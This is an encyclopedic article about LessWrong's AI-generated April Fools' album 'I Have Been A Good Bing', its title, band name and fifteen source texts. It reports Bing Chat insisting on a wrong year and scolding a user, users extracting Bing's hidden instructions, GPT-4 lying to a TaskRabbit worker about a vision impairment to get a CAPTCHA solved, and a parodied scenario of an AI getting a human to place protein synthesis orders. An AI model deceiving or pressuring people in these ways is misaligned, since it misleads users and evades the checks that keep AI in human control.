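# "I Have Been A Good Bing": LessWrong's AI-generated album of rationalist texts

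## The album, the people who released it and the names they chose

*I Have Been A Good Bing* is an album of fifteen songs that the team behind the website LessWrong released on 1 April 2024 under the name of an invented band, The Fooming Shoggoths. The album has a folk half of seven songs and a dance half of eight. The words come mostly from essays, poems and other texts that the site's regular readers already knew. Oliver Habryka (username habryka), who heads the organisation that runs the site, and a colleague, kave, posted the album. On the first day people listened through a player that the team had built into LessWrong, and within days the songs were on YouTube, Spotify and Apple Music.

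LessWrong is an online forum for essays on reasoning and on the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009. Its readers and writers, and those of a number of related blogs, are called rationalists because they aim to reason and decide better than they otherwise would. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) wrote in *Shoggoths amongst us* that many of them also believe AI is about to surpass people and may ruthlessly replace them. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, runs LessWrong and an event venue, Lighthaven. The album is an April Fools' joke by people whose work partly concerns the risks of AI, and they later confirmed that they had made the music with AI.

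### The title

The album's title comes from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023 that it had built a conversational language model into its search engine, Bing (Willison, 2024, *Notes from Bing Chat*). People on a waiting list soon got access, and one of them, the Reddit user Curious_Evolver, asked the chatbot where the new Avatar film was showing. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced long extracts from the conversation, and Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, reported on it for Fortune.

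The bot replied that *Avatar: The Way of Water* was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. Asked for the day's date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023, but then said that this was before December 2022. When the user pointed out the error, the bot kept its claim about the film and changed the year to 2022, which left the user about ten months to wait. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. Many of these replies ended in a smiling emoji, including one that complained of wasted time. When the user offered to explain, the bot refused and said, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." Shortly afterwards it added "I have been a good Bing", with another smile, and it repeated that sentence in each of its next two replies. The bot then asked the user to apologise, stop arguing or start again with a better attitude, and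 supplied clickable buttons for the first two.

A tweet by Jon Uleis spread the exchange beyond Reddit on 13 February, Pringle's article appeared on the 14th, and on the 15th Willison wrote that he wanted the line on a T-shirt. The Washington Post, in *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, printed a neater version, "You have been a bad user", which is also how LessWrong readers tend to remember it.

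The evidence for all this is screenshots, and the Post could not independently verify the ones it quoted, but the exchange is very probably real. Willison considered whether Curious_Evolver had faked the conversation and decided against it, because the poster's history looked genuine and other users were getting similar replies. When Pringle asked Microsoft about the reported replies, the spokesperson did not dispute them and said the system might make mistakes during its preview.

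Rationalists usually refer to the whole episode as "Sydney". That was Microsoft's internal code name, and it came out when users talked the bot into printing its hidden instructions, one of which told it not to disclose the name. In the Avatar conversation, as Willison gives it, the bot refers to itself only as Bing. But other users met a stranger character. Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published the instructions, asked the bot for its opinion of him and learned that its rules mattered more than not harming him. The code name stuck. When Copilot, a later Microsoft chatbot, told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died, Fortune (2024) reached back to Sydney for the comparison. That was about a month before the album, so the title was not yet an old joke. (None of the fifteen songs actually sets the exchange to music,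 which some listeners regretted.)

Microsoft blamed long conversations. In its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, it wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. In a follow-up, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. The explanation fits the Avatar conversation only loosely. The bot did repeat the user's phrase "trust me on this one", but the user was never more than blunt, and the bot's confusion about the year began within its first few replies. The five-exchange limit would still have ended the conversation before the first "good Bing", which in Willison's extracts comes no earlier than the reply to the user's tenth message.

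Some people took the quarrel about film times as a sign of danger, mainly because nobody had meant it to happen. Two large companies had set out to build a polite assistant and released one that scolded people. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger included the exchange in a list of examples on LessWrong titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), where "misaligned" means that a system behaves in ways its makers did not want. Hubinger was surprised at how bad the final stage of training seemed to be. He raised what he called the scary hypothesis, that Bing might run on a larger model than ChatGPT and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. Connor Leahy, who ran the London safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot" in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*.

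Willison, who spent the day laughing at the examples, had a more mundane theory. Microsoft might have skipped the training with human ratings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT and relied on written instructions instead, one of which asked for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". He also insisted that the program was predicting the next piece of text and had absorbed too much bad science fiction. Both men were guessing from outside, but if Willison was right, the episode is much stronger evidence about a rushed product than about what happens as models grow.

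### The band

The picture that gave the band half its name is also about training with human ratings. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and at that stage it will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then collect people's ratings of its replies and adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It accounted for much of the politeness of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

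At the end of December 2022, a Twitter user, TetraspaceWest, replied to someone else's tweet with a drawing. Goujon and Ricci, who tracked the drawing through a collection of 1,271 posts in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, describe it as a crude black-and-white Microsoft Paint sketch of two nearly identical monsters with eyes all over their tentacles. The left one is labelled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model. The right one is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and differs only in having a small smiley-face mask.

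The monsters are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), in which an ancient alien race in Antarctica breeds them as slaves. They are shapeless, can form whatever organs a task requires, and eventually destroy the civilisation that made them. This makes them an appealing image for a general-purpose language model.

The drawing depicts RLHF as changing how the model presents itself while leaving the rest of it as strange as before. In a New York Times interview that O'Toole (2024) excerpted in *Meme in AI*, the artist explained that the shoggoth stands for something that thinks in a way totally unlike humans, and that the comparison does not necessarily imply that a model is evil or sentient. O'Toole reads the image more harshly, as a creature that is indifferent to people and uses the mask to pretend to care. Leahy used the image similarly when he spoke to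 TIME about Bing, saying that the smiley face stays on if you don't push it too far.

Bing's chatbot, Sydney, connects the album's title to the band's name. After Bing told the Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and alive, a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Farrell and Shalizi (2023) retold the anecdote in *Behold the AI shoggoth*. People who already knew the drawing of the masked shoggoth saw Sydney's behavior as the mask slipping.

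The drawing assumes that there is some definite thing behind the mask. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert recounts a March 2023 argument on LessWrong over whether a model might be nothing but masks. One reply was that masks do not compute, so something underneath has to do the acting. Lambert treats the question as open. Training might hide a stable agent, pick one character out of the many a model can play, or build a character where there was no single self before. Farrell accepts that there is a vast monster behind the mask, but in his view it is the accumulated writing of human beings, seen in a form its authors no longer recognise.

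"Fooming" is older slang for improving one's own abilities very rapidly. Suppose an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version is a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner, and so on. If nothing slows this loop, a system of roughly human ability could far surpass people before they had time to react.

Yudkowsky thought this was likely and the economist Robin Hanson did not, and they argued about it in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, later collected the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. As the blogger Scott Alexander retells it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving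 many technologies over decades and each improvement giving others something to build on. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the gains accumulate inside one system or spread through a whole economy.

A fooming shoggoth is an alien mind that is outgrowing its makers, which is roughly the worst thing a rationalist can imagine. Lightcone named the album's band the Fooming Shoggoths.

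### The announcement

Habryka and kave explained how this came about through an oblivious narrator, who starts from the rationalist slogan that rationality should make people win. The narrator concedes that efforts to save the world from AI have had mixed results, so Lightcone will try something easier and become cool. The narrator researches coolness and finds three ingredients: confidence, playing an instrument and low average kinetic energy. Confidence might upset the narrator's calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Low kinetic energy makes things cool in the physical sense, but Lightcone prefers to move fast. The narrator therefore settles on the instrument and decides to pay someone else to play it.

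Lightcone advertises wherever it thinks cool people gather, such as on mailing lists for system administrators and among firms that run optical fibre directly into data centres, but nobody replies. Then, while the narrator is working on the website's performance, a support chat from Amazon's cloud computing service pops open, and "Agendra, the agent on call" offers to make the album with her band. The narrator never calls Agendra an AI. Readers have to infer it from the data centres, the band's name and the word "agent", which in this field also means a program that pursues tasks by itself.

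The band wants hardly any money. It asks for exposure and a few favours, including help with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Agendra's friends find them unfriendly to the visually impaired. This excuse almost certainly comes from a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Through a human tester who carried out its instructions, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The anecdote reflects a broader fear, reported in TIME's article on Bing, that AI systems might manipulate people into doing what they want and so keep anyone from switching them off.

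The other favour is to submit some protein synthesis orders that the band "had trouble getting approved for some reason". This parodies a scenario from a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky, in which he asked how an AI with only an internet connection could begin to act on the physical world. He proposed that it might design proteins, email the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and find someone to receive the vials and mix the contents. That person could be paid, blackmailed or fooled. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, so an AI that wanted a biological weapon would find a customer with a clean record who doesn't ask questions especially useful. The narrator fits that description and works for an organisation whose website is full of warnings about this very plan, so the joke is at least as much on Lightcone as on AI.

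The band also supplies a polite comment for the press, which resembles the way Microsoft's chatbot turned away awkward questions after the scandal of February 2023. The chatbot's usual reply, according to Fortune (2023), was "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation", followed by thanks for the user's patience. The Fooming Shoggoths say they are sorry, but they do not feel comfortable speculating about how the public will receive the album or reflecting on their own performance. They offer to help with the narrator's passwords, say they have one more protein synthesis to do before they can settle a debate once and for all, and end with the smiling emoji that Bing had used with Curious_Evolver. The narrator calls this typical modesty and promises a second album as soon as the "peptide place" restores his authorisation.

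## The fifteen songs and the texts they set

Lightcone wrote very few of the album's words. For most songs, the makers shortened an existing text and chose which lines to repeat. Each song has a "feat." credit for the author, though none of the authors sings. Those credited include four men who have died, a fictional wizard and an AI company.

The songs last about 32 minutes in total, based on the track lengths in Album Blitz's *I Have Been A Good Bing*, a listing of the streaming release. The table follows the order of the announcement. Streaming services order the folk half differently, with "Moloch" second instead of last.

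| Half | Song | Featured author | Kind of text | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | The Road to Wisdom | Piet Hein | Short poem | 2:09 |
| Folk | The Litany of Gendlin | Eugene Gendlin | Passage from a book | 1:51 |
| Folk | The Litany of Tarrrrrski | "Cap'n Tarski & E.Y." | Recited text | 2:04 |
| Folk | Thought that Faster | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Tweets | 2:34 |
| Folk | Dath Ilan's Song | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Song without a tune | 2:24 |
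| Folk | Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco | Scott Alexander | Blog post | 2:24 |
| Folk | Moloch | Allen Ginsberg | Poem | 0:41 |
| Dance | AGI and the EMH | Basil Halperin, J. Zachary Mazlish, Trevor Chow | Forum post | 2:18 |
| Dance | First they came for the epistemology | Michael Vassar | Two-line joke | 2:04 |
| Dance | Prime Factorization | Scott Alexander | Short story | 2:03 |
| Dance | We Do Not Wish to Advance | Anthropic | Company statements | 2:21 |
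| Dance | Nihil Supernum | Godric Gryffindor | Motto from a novel | 2:41 |
| Dance | More Dakka | Zvi Mowshowitz | Blog post | 2:21 |
| Dance | FHI at Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Poem | 1:25 |
| Dance | Answer to Job | Scott Alexander | Short story | 2:59 |

### Habits of thought

"The Litany of Tarrrrrski" sets a short text that rationalists recite to remind themselves to face the truth. For any statement X, it reads "If X, I desire to believe X" and "If not X, I desire to believe not X". It ends with a wish not to become attached to beliefs one may not want.

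The *Litany of Tarski* is named after Alfred Tarski, the Polish-American logician, who did not write it. (Secular Solstice's *Litany of Tarski*, a page for rationalists' midwinter gatherings, lists him as the author with a question mark.) Tarski worked out what it means to call a sentence true, and the usual illustration is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This sounds empty until someone believes something false. Yudkowsky's essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* uses a test from child psychology, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne may move it to a box. Three-year-olds keep track only of where the marble is, but four-year-olds begin to keep track of where Sally thinks it is too, so they can notice when she is wrong. Her belief that the marble is in the basket is true exactly when the marble is there. The litany turns Tarski's "if and only if" into a wish,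 in which the person reciting wants to believe that the marble is wherever it actually is.

Yudkowsky named the litany in *The Meditation on Curiosity*, on the site Read the Sequences, and offered it as a remedy for questioning one's beliefs out of duty. People who do this mostly want to *have questioned* them. They think of an objection, answer it, repeat this a few times and stop, feeling virtuous. In Yudkowsky's example, someone wonders whether a locked box contains a diamond and is busy imagining how wonderful that would be. Yudkowsky advises this person to recite both halves of the litany, then picture the box without a diamond and consider how much better it would be, in that case, to know.

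The essay supports this with a rule of probability. How sure a person is now must equal the average of how sure they might be after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Someone who is 70 per cent sure should therefore be as ready to drop to 69 as to rise to 71. Anyone who can predict which way the evidence will shift their belief on average should already have shifted it that way.

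The shanty has three such verses. The diamond comes from the essay, and the blue sky is the second example on an older LessWrong wiki page. The third verse, about hot and cool iron, comes from Yudkowsky's *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006), but omits the detail that the iron is approaching the reader's face.

LessWrong's *Litany of Tarski*, the current wiki entry, explains the litany as a reminder that beliefs should stem from reality, "from what actually is", and not from what is convenient. The makers turned that sentence into a pirate chorus by inserting "yo ho", "me lads" and "me hearties". The rest of the song adds hardly any new ideas, apart from a short bridge about seeking the truth from the depths of the ocean to the heights of the sky.

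The shanty's music changes the litany more than its lyrics do. At the midwinter gatherings, people start with harmless statements, such as that the sky is blue, and work up to "I should abandon my plans" or "We are all going to die". The shanty's crew bellows only easy-to-believe statements in unison, so the song helps people memorise the litany but gives them little practice in using it.

"The Litany of Gendlin" is much more faithful to its text, a passage from *Focusing* (1978) in which the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin argues that people can stand the truth because they are already living with it. The song keeps all the words in order, adds some wordless singing and then repeats the text from the second sentence. "The Road to Wisdom" sets a poem by Piet Hein, a Danish scientist and poet, who advised erring again and again, "but less and less and less". The singer adds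 a fourth "less" and keeps returning to it, which fits both the poem's advice and LessWrong's name.

The cuts matter more in "Thought that Faster". Its source is a Twitter exchange between Yudkowsky and the writer Sarah Constantin. *How could I have thought that faster?* (mesaoptimizer, 2024) reposted the exchange on LessWrong three weeks before the album. Yudkowsky described looking back over any slow chain of thought to find a shorter route. After a surprise, he would ask what change would have let him predict it better "without predicting a bunch of other things worse". That condition stops a person from learning too much from one surprise, but the song drops it and keeps the question. The song also drops Constantin's doubts and Yudkowsky's admission that the method might work only for him, leaving a catchy demand that everyone think faster.

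"More Dakka" takes its advice from a 2017 post in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that if something works, people should do a lot more of it unless they have a reason not to. "Dakka" is slang for gunfire in the wargame Warhammer 40,000. The refrain occurs four times in the song.

"First they came for the epistemology" consists almost entirely of a joke by Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute that Yudkowsky founded. The joke borrows the opening of Martin Niemöller's confession about the Nazis' victims, but puts epistemology, the study of how people know things, in the victims' place. It then breaks off, because people who have lost their means of knowing can't report what happened next. The song repeats the joke until it has been sung seven times, and the last time it drops the "don't" from "don't know", so the singer does know what happened.

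### AI and the people around it

"We Do Not Wish to Advance" is the only song on the album that satirizes a named company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Every line comes from Anthropic's public statements.

The singer whispers the first few lines, which come from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long statement of the company's beliefs and plans. In it, Anthropic wrote that it mostly did not publish its capabilities research, work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude.

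Then the singer calls out "Opus" at full voice, and the lyrics switch to advertising for Claude 3, which Anthropic had released on 4 March 2024, four weeks before the album. Opus was the most capable of the three Claude 3 models. According to Anthropic's announcement, as reported by AIwire (2024), it beat its peers on most common tests, from undergraduate knowledge and graduate-level reasoning to basic mathematics, and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The whispered promise returns as a chorus between the boasts. One listener took the quiet part as reassurance for people who worry about AI safety and the loud part as a shareholders' meeting. One of the makers replied that this was the intended effect.

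The editing is a little unfair. In the original, the famous sentence gives a reason for not *publishing* research, but the chorus makes it sound like a vow not to build better models. The song also omits the sentence about holding Claude back in 2022, so the "subsequently" in "We've subsequently begun deploying Claude" has nothing to refer to. The omitted sentence was the best evidence that Anthropic had ever acted on its stated wish.

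Anthropic also argued for building powerful models in a 2023 statement. It said the worst safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers would need such systems to study them. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow, and if large models prove very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from large models. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off, because safety-minded work could itself speed up the release of dangerous technology. The song quotes a shorter version of the argument from the Claude 3 announcement, the hypothesis that being at the frontier "is the most effective way to steer". It leaves out the announcement's stated aim of steering the course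 of AI towards good outcomes for society.

Even so, the song has a point. The 2023 statement defended the release of Claude partly by saying that it was no longer far ahead of what the public could already use, and no company can say that while advertising the best model on the market. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not lead it, so as not to speed up the race. This account is second-hand, and the commenter already doubted in 2023 that the first Claude fitted the description. But having heard such claims would have changed how funny readers found the shout of "Opus".

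"AGI and the EMH" sets an argument that the economist Basil Halperin, J. Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices already reflect what is known. To find out whether financial markets expected AGI soon, the three looked at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

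If people expect AI that does what its makers want and makes everyone enormously rich, they expect an extra dollar to be worth much less to them later than it is now. They therefore save less and borrow more, and lenders can charge higher interest rates. If people expect AI that kills everyone, they have even less reason to save, and rates also rise. Either way, rates should go up as soon as people form the expectation, long before the AI arrives.

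A standard formula in economics covers both cases: r = ρ + θg. The real interest rate is r, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the yearly chance that they will not be alive. The growth they expect is g, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1 and ρ is 1 per cent, ordinary growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent. If investors were sure that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent after twenty years, the yearly rate would be 31 per cent from then on, and a thirty-year bond bought today would have to pay an average of about 12 per cent. A yearly extinction risk of 5 per cent would instead add about five points to ρ. In January 2023, thirty-year American government bonds paid roughly 1.5 per cent above inflation.

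Either the markets are right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or they are badly wrong. If they are wrong, philanthropists can borrow cheaply to do good now, and anyone can make money by betting that interest rates will rise.

The weak step is the inference from investors' beliefs to prices. Investors who expect extinction may see little point in betting on it, since nobody would be alive to collect. The reply is that the bet pays off earlier, when other investors change their minds. A harder problem is that AI may not make everyone rich. People who expect it to take their jobs might save *more*, to own part of the economy before their wages disappear, which would push interest rates down.

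The lyric is the post's opening summary, almost word for word, with "In this post, we point out" and the numbered options left in. Much of the humor comes from hearing an abstract sung over a dance beat. After singing the summary once, the singer asks "So what is it?" and starts again, this time with only a fragment of the first option but all of the second. The song therefore ends as a tip to bet against the bond market, although the post set out two possibilities.

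"Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" sets a 2023 post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is probably the most widely read in the rationalist community. An early appointment has left the narrator alone among skyscrapers that ought to look like symbols of human achievement but look no more human than a termite nest. The narrator lives in the city because of AI, though the song never mentions it. The narrator could have stayed in Michigan, among lakes and little gardens, but pays an absurd rent for "front-row seats for the hinge of history".

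Two comparisons then explain why the rent is worth it. In the first, someone misses seeing the first lungfish crawl out of the water because housing was cheaper in the next tide pool. In the second, set in 65,000,000 BC, the place to be is Chicxulub, Mexico, where an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs. The narrator recommends the front-row seat even though the event might be an extinction rather than a birth.

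The song uses passages from the post, with the sentences mostly intact and no attempt at rhyme. In the post, the appointment and a miscalculated journey "find me alone" on the street. The lyric puts a full stop before "Find", an accident of layout that works rather well because it turns a complaint about scheduling into a request for company. Sung quietly over folk music, the post sounds lonelier and less sarcastic.

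"FHI at Oxford" is a poem by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity. It opens by describing the university as a creaking wheel that takes a thousand years to turn, driven by meetings, emails and rules. The university's inefficiency also leaves corners where odd plants can grow, and Bostrom presents the institute as one of these plants. He also describes it as a tweedy academic by day and a caped superhero by night, whose costume goes unnoticed at Oxford because everyone there wears a gown.

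The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, fifteen days after the album came out. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising funds starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Gwern Branwen's newsletter *April 2024 News* (2024) lists "RIP FHI" among its links and the album further down, under music.

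The poem ends cheerfully, with the superheroes safe among the mortar boards, while the song ends by returning to the thousand meetings and rules "to keep things from changing". The makers probably just needed a refrain, but the new ending is closer to what happened in Oxford, where the bureaucracy prevailed and the institute closed in the middle of April. The contract decision had been made some months before 1 April, so the makers may have known that the closure was near, although the album's announcement doesn't hint at it.

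### Death, responsibility and the universe

"Dath Ilan's Song" comes from another April Fools' joke, Yudkowsky's 2014 mock confession that he came from dath ilan, a parallel world run much more sensibly than this one. The confession included a song from that world, which mourns everyone who has died and promises that the survivors will drink to them when the last sun goes out. In *The Song of Dath Ilan*, Babcock (2015) posted the eight lines to a mailing list for rationalist rituals and asked for a tune, because the song did not seem to have one. Somebody sent a rough recording twenty minutes later. The album's version sets the same words to a new melody, repeats them once and lingers on the final toast.

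"Nihil Supernum", Latin for "nothing above", comes from Yudkowsky's fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. According to the motto, which the novel attributes to the wizard Godric Gryffindor, those who rescue others have no rescuer, parent or lord to turn to. The song goes through the Latin and the English five times. Its dance-anthem style makes the bleak text sound more like a battle cry.

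The album's shortest song, "Moloch" (41 seconds), takes a few lines from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), in which a child-eating god stands for modern industrial society. Rationalists mostly know the lines from Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), where the god stands for competition that makes everyone worse off and that nobody can escape by acting alone. For example, if the fish farms on a lake each save money by switching off their water filters, they all end up poorer. The song uses only Ginsberg's lines and doesn't include Alexander's interpretation.

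The other two songs come from short stories by Alexander. In the story behind "Prime Factorization", a man who has taken a psychedelic drug meets a cactus person and a big green bat, and asks them to factor a large number so that he can check afterwards whether they were real. They want him to get out of the car instead, which roughly means getting out of his own habits of mind. The song keeps the argument and the beings' talk of universal love, but leaves out why he wants the number factored.

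"Answer to Job" offers a solution to the problem of evil. Job asks God why the world is not perfectly happy, and God replies that a perfectly happy universe exists. A second, identical one would add nothing, so God also made every other universe with more good than bad, including Job's. Removing the flawed universes would not make Job happier, because he would not exist. The song leaves out Job's question and most of God's reasoning, and spends far more time on the blissful beings on their lotus thrones.

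### The selection

Only two of the fifteen songs, "AGI and the EMH" and "We Do Not Wish to Advance", mention AI. A generous count would be five, adding the songs about Alexander's walk through San Francisco and Bostrom's institute, and "Moloch", because the essay behind it goes on to discuss superintelligent AI. Of the other ten, six are about habits of thought and four are about death, duty, mysticism and God.

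Yudkowsky and Alexander wrote the words of seven of the fifteen songs, if the Tarski litany counts as Yudkowsky's, and Alexander made an eighth text familiar to this audience. Several of the texts were also already easy to sing or recite. The two litanies and the toast from dath ilan had circulated for years among people who like to recite such texts together.

More surprisingly, given how much LessWrong's users worry about AI, none of the songs gives a reason to think that AI is dangerous. "AGI and the EMH" mentions unaligned AI only to work out what it would do to interest rates, and the Anthropic song relies on listeners already knowing why anyone would want to slow progress down. Such reasons usually take many steps to explain and may not work well in a song. But the album sets the abstract of an economics argument to a dance beat, so length and dryness can't be the whole explanation.

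## How the songs were made

On 1 April 2024, a reader asked which tools had made the songs and whether a language model had written the lyrics. The team stayed in character and replied that this was all thanks to Agendra, who would probably not answer questions before the next day. Another reader recognised Suno, a web service that turns lyrics and a style description into a finished song, and posted a link to it.

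Some commenters were less sure that an AI had made the music. One asked because they would listen to it less if it had, and someone replied that the post made this very clear without stating it. Another disagreed, arguing that the joke needed an audience that believed an AI had made the music, so people pretending to be an AI would have written much the same post. A third had put the odds at about even until they saw "Thought that Faster" in the track list. Its text had appeared on LessWrong only weeks earlier, and they assumed that human musicians would have needed longer. Someone weakened this inference by pointing out that the text was already over two years old, and a commenter who writes songs thought that two weeks might be enough for a whole album.

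The post now opens by stating that all the music is "fully AI-generated" and that the lyrics were adapted "mostly by humans". Lightcone did not identify the exceptions. The announcement of the second album, *You Have Not Been a Good User*, describes the first as "centrally oriented around setting existing writing to song", which fits the source texts. Suno could also write lyrics, so it may have written the few lines without a known source, such as the shanty's bridge about the depths of the ocean, but one of the makers could just as easily have written them.

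Nearly everything else known about the process comes from comments the makers left under the post in the following days and weeks, when readers asked how to do the same thing.

### From text to recording

The makers first chose a text and cut it down to singable lyrics. They then pasted the lyrics into Suno, along with a short description of the genre, voice and instruments, called a style prompt. The program returned a complete recording with a tune, accompaniment and vocals.

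The program generates sound partly at random, so the same lyrics and prompt produce a different song each time. One of the makers advised a reader to "just press the generate button 3 times" after finishing any prompt, since one poor take might be bad luck but three would probably mean the prompt was at fault.

The makers could also steer Suno by writing instructions in square brackets within the lyrics, such as "instrument solo". Suno did not follow these reliably, but did so often enough for them to be useful. Raemon, another member of the team, told a colleague to use line breaks and ellipses aggressively, which changed the pacing of the singing.

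A single generation lasted a minute or two at most (readers who had used Suno disagreed about the limit), so the makers had to build longer songs in stages. They picked a point in a recording, and the program continued from there. They could redo a bad ending as often as they liked, but they could not keep a wonderful chorus and replace the dull verse before it, and the same maker also advised skipping any take that began badly. Album Blitz lists twelve of the fifteen songs as longer than two minutes, so most of them probably needed at least one extension.

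Some of the songs were apparently trimmed at the end. A reader who downloaded them noticed that a few file names contained the name of an audio-trimming website.

### The style prompts

Some of the prompts survive in a playlist on the music program's site, Suno's *Fooming Shoggoths (I Have Been A Good Bing)* (2024). The makers evidently wrote them as lists of keywords. One entry is certainly "The Litany of Tarrrrrski", because it has the right length and its prompt is "sea shanty irish pub song call-and-response crew singalongs gang vocals". Other prompts include "Medieval EDM" (electronic dance music), "crunk neo grime trap queen grimewave" and a request for a "deep old voice" over fast acoustic guitar and plucked double bass.

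Matching these to songs is mostly guesswork. The playlist has 18 entries for a 15-song album, and it may not be the one the makers linked for readers. An entry with the prompt "Contemplative indie folk" lasts 2:24, the same length as both "Dath Ilan's Song" and "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco". "Answer to Job" lasts 2:59, as do two entries with very different prompts. One prompt is for a "cosmic disco odyssey" in which "uplifting vocals ponder metaphysical questions", which would suit a song about God's reasons for creating the world. The other is for German industrial music and mentions "Das Model", a song by the electronic band Kraftwerk. Several more entries don't match any album track in length and may be rejected versions or recordings from before the trimming.

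Even someone with every prompt could not now repeat the work. Suno launched version 6 of its music models in September 2026, and its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company would retire the earlier ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

### How much work it was

The makers estimated that they went through 3,000 to 4,000 generations to get fifteen songs they were happy with, or about 200 to 270 per song. They also estimated that each song took five to ten hours, including dead ends, or 75 to 150 hours for the album.

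These figures are the makers' recollections, hedged with "probably" and "my guess", but they are compatible with each other. They imply an average of one to three minutes per generation, including the time spent cutting lyrics, rewriting prompts and listening. This is believable if the team gave up on most takes after a few seconds, as it advised others to do. However, a reader said that Suno's most expensive plan allowed only thirty-something generations a day. At that rate, one account would have needed about three months for 3,000, so either the team had several accounts or the reader had the limit wrong.

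AI may not have made the songs faster to produce. The songwriter in the comments estimated that someone fluent on an instrument could work out a song's chords in two to eight hours and, with hired professionals, make a decent recording in another two to eight. That total of 4 to 16 hours overlaps with Lightcone's 5 to 10, though the songwriter was describing a "decent-ish" result and admitted to spending much longer in practice. With Suno, the team clearly didn't need to hire professionals or play any instruments.

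Making songs with Suno was much quicker for people who were less selective. One reader generated ten songs from Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics, kept three, and apologized for their quality. Lightcone kept perhaps one take in a hundred, even counting every take in songs that combined two or three, so it spent most of its time finding takes it liked.

### Where the program went its own way

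In "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco", the singer reads the date 65,000,000 BC as "sixty-five thousand thousand". One listener, who had played the song many times, thought this was a deliberate poetic choice until the makers shared the prompts and the listener learned that the reading came from the program.

The program's tendency to drop words may also explain other oddities on the album, such as the missing "don't" at the end of Vassar's joke and the shortened first option in "AGI and the EMH". The makers may have planned these changes, or heard them and decided to keep them.

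The same goes for the whispering and shouting in "We Do Not Wish to Advance", which one of the makers called the intended effect. Someone may have asked for a whisper in square brackets, or it may have turned up in one take out of two hundred and someone recognised how well it suited Anthropic. The two are less different than they sound, because a maker who rejects every take without the whisper has also decided that the song should have one.

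The team could not get some changes to work. A reader suggested that a pirate version of the Tarski litany should be about a chest of treasure instead of a box with a diamond. One of the makers replied that the team had spent "much sweat and some tears" on something like that, "but the Shoggoths are fickle".

One listener made a more technical complaint. Suno generated a sound wave with the voice and instruments already mixed together. There was no score or separate vocal track, so nobody could correct a wrong note or re-record a line. The listener blamed this for the thousands of discarded takes and proposed a different design. One AI would split existing recordings into separate instruments and voices, and a second would turn each instrument into written notes and a small set of sound samples. A third, trained on the results, would compose music in that form, which a person could then edit.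 A developer who had built an AI for writing melodies agreed that something like this would suit professional musicians better. Such a tool would have helped with the diamond, because the team could have changed two words and kept the tune.

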